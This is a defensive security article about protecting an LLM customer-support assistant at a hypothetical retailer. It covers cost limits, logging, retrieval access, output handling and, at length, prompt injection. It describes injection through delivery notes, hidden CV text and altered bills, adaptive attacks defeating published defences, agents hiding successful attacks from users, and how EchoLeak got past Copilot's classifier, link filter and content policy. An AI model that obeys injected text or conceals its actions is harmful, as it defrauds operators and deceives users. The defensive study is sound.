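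Limits on what an agent can access have to be in code. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* points out that telling an agent in its prompt to stay away from a system does not enforce anything, and OWASP recommends that downstream systems authorise every request. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. Least privilege therefore carries over better than controls that have to interpret text.

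Chains of agents are more difficult to handle. If the retailer's assistant asks a courier company's agent to redirect a parcel, that agent may see only that the retailer sent the request. OWASP's *Input threats*, another part of the AI Exchange, recommends that each call carry a verifiable reference to both the delegating agent and the person who started the chain. It also warns that trust does not pass along automatically. If the retailer trusts the courier's agent, and that agent trusts a third company's agent, the retailer has no reason to trust the third company's agent.

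The team also needs a way to stop the assistant. Replacing a key in the secrets vault may leave temporary credentials valid until they expire, so Microsoft asks for a fast shutdown that invalidates them. OWASP adds that the shutdown must not depend on the agent's cooperation. None of these controls can show whether a permitted action is the right one. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions still passes authentication, because authentication only confirms its identity.

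### Counting cost instead of requests

The retailer limits how many messages a customer can send per minute. This addresses floods of requests, but not the two other ways to overload an application that OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes: a single very large input, and requests that need an especially large amount of computation.

One message can be expensive because an agent often sends its whole context to the model again on every pass through its loop. If the context starts with *c* tokens, each pass adds *d* tokens and the model runs *k* times, the model reads this many tokens in total:

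**k × c + d × k(k − 1)/2**

Suppose an ordinary refund chat starts with 4,000 tokens, grows by 1,000 with each pass and needs two passes, so the model processes 9,000 tokens in total. An attacker pastes in enough text to start at 20,000 tokens and words the request to keep the assistant looking things up for 40 passes. The model then processes 1.58 million tokens, about 176 times as many, but the request still counts as one message toward the limit.

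At a hypothetical price of £2 per million tokens, the ordinary message costs about 2p and the attacker's £3.16. If the retailer allows ten messages a minute, one account could run up about £1,900 in charges in an hour without breaking the limit. These figures exclude the extra cost of the model's output and any discount for repeated text.

Invicti reports that OWASP built the 2026 entry around this imbalance between the attacker's costs and the victim's. OWASP now calls for token-based cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent when its consumption becomes abnormal. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can turn into "dozens or hundreds of operations". He recommends budgets per user and per session, along with limits on steps, tool calls, running time and simultaneous requests.

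A monthly budget is too slow to replace these. Microsoft's *TokenOps* explains that such a cap acts on a total known only after the expensive run has finished. Even if the provider updated the total instantly, a £3,000 cap would let the attack above continue for more than an hour and a half, then switch off the assistant for every customer until the next month.

The retailer's code can instead check the budget before each model call. It adds the run's cost so far to the maximum cost of the next call, and stops if the total is over the limit. This requires a maximum length for the model's answer, because nobody knows the actual length in advance. If the code also limits the starting context to 6,000 tokens, each addition to 1,000 and the number of passes to eight, the model can read at most 76,000 tokens per message, which costs about 15p. A genuine complaint that needs a ninth pass can go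 to a member of staff.

An attacker can open many accounts, so OWASP's *Input threats* recommends an overall limit as well as one per user. But an attacker who uses up the overall limit shuts out everyone else. The retailer could reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for customers who have ordered before. Someone who stole the access key for the model provider would bypass all these checks, so the key needs its own spending limit at the provider.

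Request limits are still useful because they slow down attackers who experiment. OWASP calculates that 10,000 attempts at one per minute take about 167 hours. But the retailer chose its limit of ten a minute to protect its servers, and that limit allows 100 attempts in ten minutes. In that time, an attack that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts will probably work at least once. A team that builds its programme on ISO 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, may not notice the problem because, according to OWASP, the catalogue has no control for rate limiting.

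### Models, skills and articles as dependencies

Dependency scanning can catch many of the problems in the GitHub advisories, but about a fifth of the advisories had no fix when Shifat and colleagues collected their data.

A scanner that reads only package lists also misses model files. Ma and colleagues describe a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for LLMs, that let a crafted model file run an attacker's code when a program loaded it. The scanner could warn about the library but not the file. A team that downloads models therefore needs to list each file and its source, check its digital signature, and prefer formats that store only numbers. The signature shows who published the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the model has hidden behaviour.

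The retailer rents its model, so it has no such files to check. It may still add skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task. Singh and colleagues report that attackers can hide malicious code in the examples in a skill's documentation, and the agent then copies and runs that code. A conventional scanner may skip documentation because ordinary programs do not execute it. OWASP's *General controls* counts skills as part of the supply chain, along with data, models, model hosting and outside services that agents connect to while running.

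At the retailer, a second developer approves every code change, but one employee can edit a help article alone, and the assistant will repeat the new text to customers. To protect against poisoning, the retailer has to extend change control to every article the assistant retrieves, with a named author, a second person's approval and a way to restore the previous version. An approver can still miss a false statement that looks reasonable.

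The advisories give little guidance on poisoning. Only seven of the 100 involved it, and the most frequent weakness paired with it was unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds stored data without checking whether the data can run code. Poisoning can also happen without any flaw in how software loads data, such as when a well-written help article contains a forged bank account number.

### Access checks for retrieved and memorised data

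The retailer's search index stores each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Ordinary access control can keep customers from seeing the staff articles in that index if the check happens during retrieval, before the text reaches the model. Telling the model in a prompt to keep those articles secret does not replace this check.

If the search picks the five best passages and then removes the forbidden ones, a customer whose question mostly matches staff articles may get no useful text. Filtering by permission first avoids this. The index must also be updated when the source changes, or the assistant will still have access to articles that have become private.

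Attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from its embeddings, a technique called embedding inversion. Singh and colleagues give the example of a support platform that indexes chat transcripts containing password reset links. The index therefore needs the same protection as the transcripts, and deleting a transcript should also delete its embeddings.

The rule of collecting and sharing as little data as possible still helps prevent sensitive information disclosure, but the team should apply it in the code that builds the model's context. A program may have good reason to read a customer's full record, but the assistant needs only a few of those fields to discuss a broken kettle. The context should include only those fields, because the model may repeat anything it receives and the text also goes to an outside model provider.

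Access control stops working once a model has learned the data, because the model can memorise fragments of its training text, such as an address, without storing who is allowed to see them. Singh and colleagues report that available remedies, such as adding statistical noise during training, often reduce the model's performance and sometimes fail to remove everything. The retailer avoids the problem as long as it does not train a model on its customers' chats.

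### Wrong answers without an attacker

None of the retailer's twelve controls would prevent the assistant from telling a customer that the returns period is 60 days when it is 30. The mistake involves no break-in, every request is authorised, and the firewall has nothing to block.

Ordinary code should handle the part that can be fixed. A program can calculate whether an order is still within the returns period and give the model the result, so a wrong reading of the rules cannot trigger a refund. The assistant can still state the rule wrongly in its answer. For free text, Singh and colleagues list fact-checking, retrieval from trusted sources, links from each claim to its evidence, and human review. Each has limits. Retrieval repeats errors in an outdated article, and human review of every chat would remove much of the reason for having an assistant.

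These are mostly quality measures, so a gap analysis that draws only on a security catalogue may leave the row empty or fill it with something irrelevant. The retailer's team had entered central logging, which can reveal a wrong answer afterwards but cannot prevent it. A more useful entry would be a regular test that checks the assistant's answers to common customer questions against the current policy, with a stated limit on wrong answers.

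### Logs that can reconstruct an incident

Suppose an accountant asks why the shop refunded £60 for a kettle that arrived intact. The order API's log shows that the assistant made a valid call on behalf of the customer who owned the order, but not whether it misread the rules or followed an instruction in the delivery note.

Based on the recommendations in OWASP's *Input threats*, the retailer would need these records, linked by a common identifier:

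- **Request:** the time, the customer, the session and the message.
- **Context:** which articles and order notes the code included, in which versions, and which permission filters the search used.
- **Configuration:** the versions of the model and the system prompt.
- **Output and action:** the model's answer, each tool call with its arguments and identity, any human approval, and the result.
- **Changes to sources:** who added or edited each note or article, and when.

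With these records, an investigator can start from the refund, find the model call that requested it, identify the note in its context, and see that the customer typed the note at checkout. The log must include the model's output because running the same request again may produce a different answer. If the model also writes out its reasoning, the investigator can use it as a clue, but OWASP warns that it may not accurately describe what the model computed.

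A log of every full context would hold sensitive data, so OWASP recommends recording identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints calculated from the text) for retrieved text. A hash can confirm that a given note is the one the model read, but it cannot restore a note that somebody has since edited or deleted, so the retailer has to keep old versions of its notes and articles for as long as it may need to investigate. It should also store the logs where the assistant cannot change them.

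OWASP considers the logging and monitoring controls in ISO 27002 a sufficient basis but says they give no detail on AI attack patterns. The retailer's staff would have to define those patterns, such as several refunds just under £100 on one account.

Larry Maccherone, who objected to the high rank of excessive agency, told ReversingLabs that organisations should invest in fast feedback instead of more approval gates. He argued that an agent behaves slightly differently on every run and nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. Good logs make this feedback possible, but a refund is hard to recover once the bank has paid it. If the retailer holds each refund for an hour before payment, it can still stop the refund after an alert.

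## Gaps around prompt injection

For seven of the ten OWASP categories, a team can start from a control it already has. Prompt injection is harder because the closest existing controls detect code or malformed data, but an injected instruction is usually a well-formed sentence in a field meant for ordinary text.

### Direct and indirect injection

Injection is direct when the attacker types it into the application, for example when a customer falsely tells the retailer's assistant that a manager has approved a refund. It is indirect when the attacker puts it in material that the model reads later. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden sentence telling the recruiter's software to approve the applicant for interview. The recruiter may never see the sentence.

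The retailer's order-note path is also indirect:

1. A customer orders a £60 kettle and types an instruction into the delivery notes.
2. The checkout page stores the notes in the order record.
3. The kettle arrives intact, but the customer opens the chat and complains about it.
4. The assistant's code fetches the order record and adds it to the context, next to the refund rules.
5. The model computes its reply from all of this text and writes a refund request.
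6. The order API confirms that the order belongs to the customer and pays.

No step involves malformed data or a failed permission check. In the recruiter's case, an outsider deceives an honest user, whereas the retailer's customer is both the user and the attacker. Many published defences assume an honest user, so the retailer cannot adopt them unchanged.

### Why a model has no parameterised query

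A parameterised query keeps a customer's text out of the SQL command. This is possible because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) relates this fix to earlier ones for buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which engineers brought under control by changing the structure of the software rather than by getting better at spotting hostile input. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and the measurements the paper cites show that neither prompting nor further training reliably creates that separation inside a model.

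A developer can still label the order note as untrusted data. David C notes that even simple tags around outside text can make injection harder. But the tagged note can still influence the model. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero".

David C suggests replacing the SQL comparison with an older idea, the confused deputy. This is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The retailer's customer isn't allowed to issue refunds, but the assistant is, so the customer tricks the assistant into issuing one. Developers can fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable" because no fix removes the risk completely.

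A team should therefore ask what an attacker could do by calling each tool directly, since that is now the worst case rather than a strange answer in the chat. He advises that the task may not suit an LLM if the organisation can't accept the risk that remains after it has limited the tool.

The choice of comparison also affects which controls a team finds in a catalogue. Singh and colleagues match prompt injection to confused-deputy attacks, but the CWE codes they list beside it include the one for SQL injection. A team that looks up that code will find advice to use parameterised queries. The retailer's order search may already use them, and they do not protect against the note.

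### The controls that teams usually list

Six controls commonly appear beside prompt injection in a gap analysis.

| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall patterns | Known attack phrases and ordinary web attacks | The same request in new words |
| Input validation | Free text in a field that needs only a number or a choice | Instructions in a field that needs free text |
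| Authentication | Anonymous attackers | Signed-in customers, and hostile text from elsewhere |
| Warnings in the system prompt | Some crude attacks | Text that an attacker has adapted to the warning |
| Injection classifiers | Many known attacks | Text that doesn't look like an instruction |
| Model training | Most attacks similar to those in the training | New kinds of attack, and some repeated attempts |

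The retailer's firewall inspects the delivery notes at checkout, perhaps days before the model reads them, and treats them like any other form field. Adding phrases to its block list won't help much.

Input validation is more useful where it can remove free text. If the checkout offered only a list of delivery options, a customer could not write an instruction to the assistant there. Couriers need directions that no list can anticipate, but the assistant seldom needs them to discuss a broken kettle. The retailer can therefore leave customers' delivery notes out of the context, which closes this entry point with almost no loss of function. Couriers' notes are harder to drop, because a report of a crushed box is evidence for a genuine claim.

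With authentication, the retailer knows who placed the order and wrote the note. That helps an investigation and may deter some fraud, but it doesn't make the text safe for the model to process.

Warnings, classifiers and training depend on how a model responds to language, so only experiments can show how well they work.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. Their automated methods generated a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

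Two of the defences modify the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the context to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1 per cent with a fixed set of attacks, but rose above 95 per cent for both defences with the adaptive search.

Training on known attacks did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, succeeded 2 per cent of the time when they were fixed and 96 per cent when they were adaptive. Among the classifiers, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let through more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks, and PIGuard let through 71 per cent. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

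These rates show what a determined attacker can achieve, so they don't estimate the share of hostile notes that would succeed at a shop. The researchers assumed ample computing power, and their search received each classifier's confidence score after every attempt, whereas someone attacking the retailer learns only whether a refund arrives.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against an attacker closer to the one considered here, who can place text where the agent will read it but learns only which attempts succeed. A separate LLM uses those results to rewrite the text over six rounds. On GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, the defence PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0 per cent of the adaptive ones succeed. That is far below the 71 per cent in the other experiment, though the two used different models and tasks.

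One of their cases closely resembles the order-note path. A user asks an agent to pay a bill that an attacker has altered. PIGuard removed the fixed attack, which openly addressed the AI. The adaptive version looked like ordinary billing information, so PIGuard passed it on unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

An order note could likewise make a false statement about the order without giving any instruction. A classifier that looks for instructions would miss it, and a human clerk might believe it too. The retailer therefore needs a rule about what counts as evidence for a refund, however good its classifier becomes.

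The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard in place, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time when the user specified the action and its details, but 54.2 per cent when the user left the choice of action to the material the agent read. Customers write requests like "Please sort out my order", which is closer to the second kind, so the retailer's tests should include vague complaints as well as precise ones.

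Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. A classifier therefore deserves partial credit in a gap analysis, though its false alarms count against it.

### Filters on the chat box only

In a typical gap, a team filters only what users type. People expect attacks through the chat box, and its input already arrives in a web request that a firewall can inspect. The rest of the model's context comes from systems that the team regards as its own.

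| Entry point | Who can put text there | Retailer's current checks on the content |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Anyone with an account | Firewall patterns and schema validation |
| Customers' delivery notes | Anyone who places an order | Firewall patterns at checkout |
| Couriers' notes | Courier staff, or anyone who breaks into their system | None |
| Help articles | Any employee who can edit them | None |
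| Tool results | Whoever wrote the data that the tool returns | None |
| Stored memory, if added | Anyone who influenced an earlier chat | None |
| Photographs and voice messages, if added | Anyone who can send them | None |

According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP entry covers prompt injections that persist in memory or in a collection of retrieved documents and affect every later session that reads from either. Clearing the chat doesn't remove them. If the retailer adds memory, it should keep each customer's memory separate, record where each entry came from, and be able to delete entries.

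Images and audio need their own tests, because a text filter may never process the words inside a photograph. Kroll exploited this kind of gap when it tested automatic refunds based on receipt photographs. Invicti describes instructions in images, audio and video as an increasingly practical and mostly undefended attack route.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks through these other inputs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One method was poisoned memory, and the targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

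If the retailer uses a classifier, the best place to run it is where the code assembles the context, because all text passes through there. A filter at the chat box misses the courier's note, and a filter at checkout misses notes that customers wrote before the retailer installed it. The classifier has to run again after every tool call, since each result adds new text.

### Better training and better models

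Training may still be useful despite the failures of MetaSecAlign and similar defences. Nasr and colleagues point out that training made image recognition models robust only when developers generated new attacks against the models as they trained them. LLM suppliers now do something similar.

OpenAI uses an attacking model called GPT-Red to train its products. GPT-Red learns by playing against a varied group of defending models that are also learning, according to The Hacker News (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained with GPT-Red, had one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct injection test as GPT-5.5, a model four months older. This is a large improvement, but the test doesn't cover indirect injections such as the order note.

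OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company also runs automated attacks on a finished product, its browser agent, to find and patch weaknesses before criminals use them. Customers who rent a model benefit from such work without doing it themselves.

However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times over. A supplier's count of attacks is therefore a poor measure of protection. The retailer should also ask how varied the attacks were and whether the test attacks were new to the model.

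The choice of model still greatly affects how often prompt injection succeeds. In AutoDojo, fixed attacks succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini without any added defence, but 0.3 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5. Adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 1.8 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5. Switching to Claude Haiku 4.5 reduced attack success more than adding PIGuard to GPT-4o-mini did, and it did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed.

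A model with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable in specific scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public competition with 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5 per cent, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that worked on this model also worked on the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while attacks developed on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. An attacker could therefore test attacks on a strong public model before using them on a target application.

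The participants knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, so the researchers treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The figures also describe models from 2025. The organisers have since repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a team choosing a model should look for the latest results.

Even if a defense cuts the success rate of each attempt to one-sixth, an attacker who makes six times as many attempts has about the same chance of succeeding at least once as before.

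### Designs that limit the harm

Containment restricts what the model may do and what its output may reach, on the assumption that some injections will succeed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP considers this the most effective approach.

David C recommends a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, a customer may request a refund but not grant one, so an assistant that has read a customer's note should be able to submit a refund claim but not approve it. Ordinary code or a member of staff then decides.

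#### Separating reading from acting

One way to apply this rule is to split the work between two models. One reads the notes but has no tools, and the other can call tools but never receives the notes. Ordinary code passes information between them in a restricted form.

At the retailer, the reading model could choose one of four values for each note: damaged, lost, late or other. This prevents an attacker from passing a sentence to the acting model, but the attacker can still make the reading model choose "damaged". The value should therefore help route the complaint and not decide whether the retailer pays.

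The separation fails if the code later passes the original note to the acting model, perhaps because a developer wants friendlier replies. The restriction also discards details that the four values can't express. Narisetty and colleagues classify this two-model pattern as one that requires rebuilding the agent, so it suits a new application better than an existing one.

#### Tracking where data came from

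In CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, a model turns the user's request into a small program before it reads any untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy can then block a payment to a bank account number that came from an altered bill, however convincing the bill looks.

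The interpreter checks a value's origin rather than its wording, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. But this check depends on the origins being labelled correctly. Narisetty and colleagues warn that designs like this usually treat the user's input as trusted, which is wrong if the user pastes in text from a stranger. Another system, FIDES, treats unlabelled data as trusted by default.

A policy that trusts the user doesn't protect the retailer from a dishonest customer, because that customer is the user. If the customer asks for a refund and gives the order number, both values come from the user, so the policy would allow the call. The retailer needs a policy that requires the reason for a refund to come from its own records or a member of staff. A courier's scan that marks the parcel as damaged could count, but a sentence in the delivery notes could not.

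#### Approval for consequential actions

When the planned check in the order API holds a refund above £100, the approver must see the original evidence as well as the assistant's summary. A manipulated assistant could give the approver a plausible reason for an undue refund. In most scenarios in the public competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user, and participants achieved this thousands of times.

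If the retailer handles 200 refund requests a day, 30 of them above £100, and staff need three minutes to review each one, the larger requests take an hour and a half. Reviewing all 200 would take ten hours, and tired reviewers would probably begin to approve without looking. Larry Maccherone's objection to adding more gates is strongest against reviewing every request. Reviewing only refunds above a threshold focuses staff on the largest losses, but the threshold has to apply to the total an account receives over a period, or the attacker will make several smaller claims.

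### The cost in usefulness

AutoDojo measured how each defence affects ordinary work. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when not under attack, followed by the percentage of fixed and adaptive attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | Fixed / adaptive attacks | Claude Haiku 4.5: tasks completed | Fixed / adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
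| None | 66.7 | 58.6 / 52.4 | 70.2 | 0.3 / 1.8 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 68.4 | 39.3 / 40.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 43.9 | 0.0 / 28.0 | 47.4 | 0.0 / 0.8 |
| Progent, rules for tool calls | 63.2 | 8.2 / 7.7 | 63.2 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| CaMeL, tracking of data origin | 26.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 40.4 | 0.3 / 0.5 |

PIGuard removed harmless text that the agents needed, so they completed about a third fewer tasks. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that limit the agent's privileges, gave better protection and reduced task completion less. CaMeL gave the best protection on GPT-4o-mini but cut the number of completed tasks by more than half. On Claude Haiku 4.5, attack rates were already so low that CaMeL could prevent little, yet it still lowered task completion by about 30 percentage points. Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences in the table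 mean little.

CaMeL appeared to perform much better in its developers' own test. Narisetty and colleagues report that the model completed 77 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens with it. That test used o3, a larger reasoning model. Writing a correct program in advance is probably harder for small models, which would explain at least part of the difference.

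Results also depend on the tasks. On a second set, covering shopping, software projects and everyday errands, the two tested models completed 46.7 and 36.7 per cent of tasks without a defence, but both completed fewer than 7 per cent with Progent. CaMeL needs a separate policy for each kind of application, and in an earlier test on these tasks, agents using it completed none. ROPE, a newer system that tracks where data comes from, avoided such a large loss. Some researchers worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

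A support assistant has an easier task than these general agents. It uses a few tools in predictable ways, so the retailer can write the rules by hand. A check in the order API on refunds above £100 has no effect on questions about delivery times or on small refunds. The retailer can measure how much the check hinders the assistant by running its 100 genuine complaints with and without the check and counting how many the assistant resolves correctly and how many it sends to staff.

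### Better filters or better containment?

The case for relying on better models to resist prompt injection is stronger than it was in 2025. Models have become much harder to fool, and this defense requires no extra work from the customer and need not hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Better models also help where containment can't, since rules that block tool calls don't stop an injected article from making the assistant tell customers something false, or stop data from leaving through text that a browser displays.

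The experimental evidence for containment is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers tested most of these systems on fixed attacks, the same method that had made prompts and classifiers look safe. In their own test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. A handwritten adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. These results are encouraging, but they cover one attack template and one weak model.

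In AutoDojo's broader evaluation, adaptive attacks raised the success rate only slightly against Progent, ROPE and CaMeL, but more than doubled it against DRIFT, which relies partly on an LLM to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. A containment rule is therefore more dependable when ordinary code enforces it. Neither study used the strongest attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence in detail and can access the model's internal values.

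For the retailer, a better model reduces the number of successful attacks, while a refund limit reduces the loss from each one. Suppose the retailer receives 500 hostile notes a year, 2 per cent of them succeed, and the average undue refund is £300. The expected loss is £3,000 a year. A model that fails one-sixth as often reduces it to £500. Keeping the old model and limiting each refund to £100 reduces it only to £1,000, so on these figures the better model is the better purchase.

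The calculation changes if someone finds a wording that works half the time and shares it online. Without a limit on automatic refunds, the same 500 notes would then cost £75,000. The retailer can't rule this out by testing, but it could program the order API to stop automatic refunds once they reach twice the usual daily total. If that total is normally £1,000, automatic refunds can't exceed £2,000 a day, even if every attack succeeds. Once refunds reached the limit, honest customers would wait longer for theirs.

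Containment should therefore come first wherever the assistant can move money, change records or send data. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth gave ReversingLabs similar advice, to spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. Since the retailer rents its model, it should also choose one with good results against indirect attacks. A classifier is worth adding if it catches attacks in the retailer's own tests without blocking many genuine complaints.

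On the map, the team replaces "web application firewall" in the order-note row with the controls it plans: keeping customer delivery notes out of the context, taking the refund reason from the retailer's own records, and limiting both single and total refunds. Each control remains untested until someone attacks it. The team also adds an alert for refund calls that the order API rejects. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so a series of failed calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

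## Gaps in checking what the model produces

A successful injection does no harm until the model's output reaches a sink. Many teams validate what users send but pass the model's answer to the next component as if their own developers had written it. This is unsafe because anyone who can put text into the context can influence the answer. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* likens unchecked output to giving users indirect access to extra functions, and advises developers to treat the model like any other user. *Trusting AI Output?*, a guide from the sign-in software maker Auth0, similarly describes the model as an interpreter of untrusted user input.

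*Output As Payload* (2026), a post on the practitioner blog tianpan.co, asserts that most teams release products without defending any of their output channels. Firmer evidence comes from NVIDIA, whose in-house red team has assessed dozens of AI applications. Two of the team's three most significant findings are applications that run code written by the model and chat windows that display active links and images from the model's output.

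Shifat and colleagues assigned 12 of their 100 sampled GitHub advisories to improper output handling. Ten of the 12 also involved prompt injection, and seven involved excessive agency as well. In one of these, an attacker's prompt shapes an argument that the model passes to a tool, no code checks the argument, and the tool runs it as a command.

### A control for each sink

Each sink needs a different control, but a gap analysis that lists "output validation" as one control hides this. The table below combines advice from OWASP, NVIDIA and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre with the controls that security teams already use for each sink.

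| Sink | What hostile output can do | Matching control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: text | Run a script in the reader's session | Encoding for the exact place in the page, and a content policy that blocks scripts inside the text | False or offensive statements |
| Browser: images and links | Send data to an outside server | List of allowed destinations | Leaks through an allowed site |
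| Database | Read, change or delete records | Parameterised queries and a restricted account | Wrong values in a permitted query |
| Shell or code runner | Take over the server | Isolation from secrets, other users and the network | Misuse of data inside the isolated area |
| Terminal | Hide or overwrite what a person sees | Removal of escape sequences | Misleading text that stays visible |
| File system | Reach files outside the intended folder | File names that the application generates | Wrong content in the right file |
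| Tool call | Trigger an action | Schema check and authorisation | A permitted action that nobody wanted |
| Email | Lure the recipient to a false site | Encoding and a list of allowed link destinations | False promises |

Parameterised queries protect a database only if developers write the command and the model supplies just the values. Some applications let the model write the whole query so that staff can ask questions in plain English. Parameters can't help there, because the model writes both the command and the data. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks such an application to delete every table, and it does. A read-only account would prevent the deletion, but it could still reveal other customers' orders unless the team also limits which rows it can read.

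Applications that run model-written code are harder to secure. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a flaw in PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it. PandasAI already filtered out dangerous operations, but NVIDIA's testers got around the filter by calling functions from unapproved libraries that the approved ones had imported. On 20 November 2024, the maintainers confirmed a fix for the original attack. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them a new version of the attack that still worked.

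NVIDIA concludes that filtering generated code is a useful extra layer but that only isolation gives a reliable boundary. It promotes its own isolation toolkit, but the quick return of the attack supports its advice. The isolation also has to come from the operating system. As NVIDIA explains in its guidance on coding agents, an application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but that check is not enough once the call has started another program.

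NVIDIA recommends avoiding generated code where possible and instead matching the model's answer to a fixed set of permitted functions. The retailer's assistant already works this way, since it can request a refund but cannot write a program to issue one.

Terminals are easy to overlook because they seem to display plain text. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* describes command-line tools that print model output without handling control characters, which lets the output move the cursor, clear the screen or hide text. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) gives an example in which an escape sequence prints white text on a white background, so the user can't see the text but a model can still read it. At the retailer, an engineer who reads the assistant's logs in a terminal could miss the line that explains an undue refund. The log viewer should show escape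 sequences as ordinary characters.

### Template encoding in the chat and in emails

The retailer's category table lists template encoding as the control for improper output handling. It works in the shop's own pages, but the three attack paths in this category lead elsewhere:

- An answer in the chat contains a script, which runs in the customer's browser. Template encoding could stop this, but the chat window bypasses it. The browser content policy doesn't stop it either, because the shop allows scripts written directly into a page.
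- An answer contains an image address that carries order details to an outside server. The content policy blocks images from unapproved sites, and a test has confirmed this.
- A drafted email contains a link to a false payment page. Neither control applies.

Adding the same encoding to the chat window would close the first path, but developers could wrongly assume that it also makes links and images safe. Many chat windows accept Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to mark bold text, links and images. HTML encoding leaves most of that punctuation unchanged, so if the program that draws the window encodes the answer and then converts the Markdown, every link and image in the answer becomes active.

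A safer program converts the Markdown first and keeps only a short list of elements, such as paragraphs and bold text. It then checks the destination of each remaining link and displays everything else as plain text. The retailer's assistant doesn't need to show images, so the program can drop them all. It can also limit links to the shop's help pages.

Emails need their own solution because staff send the drafts from a mail program that does not use the shop's templates. Encoding would stop HTML in a draft, but it would leave a plain web address mostly unchanged, and many mail programs turn such addresses into links. Staff may notice a strange address but could easily miss one that differs from the shop's by a single letter. The retailer can avoid this by letting the model choose between emails that people have written. Ordinary code then fills in the name, item and amount from the order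 record and adds any link.

Vendors have dealt with links in different ways. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an email with injected instructions caused the assistant to hide inbox data as invisible characters in a link for the user to click. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its business assistant by no longer displaying links. NVIDIA considers disabling active content a last resort and suggests showing users the full address before they leave the site. That helps people who read addresses carefully, but a list of allowed destinations does not rely on users to check them.

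As with the refund check, testers can skip the model and feed sample answers directly to the program that displays the chat. The samples should include a script, an image, a bare web address and every way of writing a link in Markdown. Testers then watch which addresses the browser contacts.

### Three output failures and the controls around them

#### EchoLeak

In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot had three controls that should have kept an outsider from stealing data through it. Aim Security found a way past all three and named the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the company's account. An attacker emailed an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions to put confidential data into a web address in the answer.

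The controls failed for different reasons:

- **Input classifier.** It looked for instructions aimed at the AI, but the email read like a request to its human recipient.
- **Link filter.** It removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only one of the ways to write them in Markdown.
- **Content policy.** It blocked images from unapproved sites. One approved Microsoft service would fetch any address passed to it, so the browser contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft's server contacted the attacker.

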